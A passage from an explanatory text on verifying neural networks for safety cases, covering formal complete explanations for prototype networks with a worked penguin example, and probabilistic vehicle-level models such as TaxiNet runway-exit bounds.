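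Such a monitor needs no pixel definition of an eye, but it proves nothing about new images. Engineers must test whether the concept models detect eyes correctly. They should also test whether those models fail on the same images as the main network, which is a real risk because both use the same inner layers.

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) developed a way to prove that a prototype network's explanation is complete, meaning that every image that fits the explanation would get the same label. ProtoPNet's usual explanation, which lists the highest-scoring prototypes, often fails this test.

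The example network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The last two columns give each prototype's weight for each species.

| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Emperor weight | Royal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

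The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network outputs "royal penguin", and the usual explanation would be the royal beak. But another image could have the same royal beak score and scores of 6 and 7 for the two emperor features. The emperor total would then be 137, and the label would change even though the explanation still applied.

Adding the second-highest score to the explanation solves the problem in this case. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores more than 3, the worst case for "royal" is that the emperor beak and the belly each score 3 and the crest scores 0. The totals are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the label is certain. The explanation now includes the fact that the evidence for an emperor penguin was weak, which a list of reasons for "royal" would leave out.

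Real networks need much longer explanations. Making the label certain took an average of 239 prototypes for photographs of 200 bird species, 25 for cars and 9 for handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations from their networks were misleading, and they accept that few people could make sense of the complete ones.

A long explanation may still be a useful warning that the network is wrong. Explanations needed an average of 217 prototypes when the network named the right bird and 352 when it named the wrong one. For cars, the figures were 12 and 141. *Beyond L2* extends the method to newer kinds of prototype network. Engineers still have to test whether a high score for "royal beak" means that the photograph shows one.

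### Splitting the vehicle instead of the object

Other researchers divide the whole vehicle into components and do not try to prove anything about the network. Watson and colleagues (2025) take this approach, as do several studies of TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera to help steer an aircraft on the ground. The researchers test the network to measure how often it makes each kind of error, then use those error rates in place of the network in a mathematical model of the vehicle. A tool can then prove a limit on, for example, the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway.

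Suppose an aircraft will leave the runway if its network misjudges its position twice in a row, and the network is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that any two consecutive readings are both wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But two camera images taken a moment apart look almost the same. If one mistake makes the next reading wrong half the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, ten times higher. The proof is correct in both cases, but engineers have to find out from testing which model describes the aircraft, and measure the error rates in the conditions where it will operate.

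For a safety case, this is clearly better than a proof about pixels because it concerns what the vehicle does and how often it could cause harm. It also works with networks of any size, but it offers little protection against attackers.

Engineers could use the same method with a part-based system. For the German sign recogniser, they could measure how often a roadwork sign produces each faulty list of parts, including the one that matches a yield sign. They would put the part rule into the model unchanged, and a tool could calculate how often the car would fail to prompt the driver. If they then changed the rule so that an uncertain symbol also triggered the prompt, they could recalculate that figure without retesting the detector, as long as they had recorded its scores.
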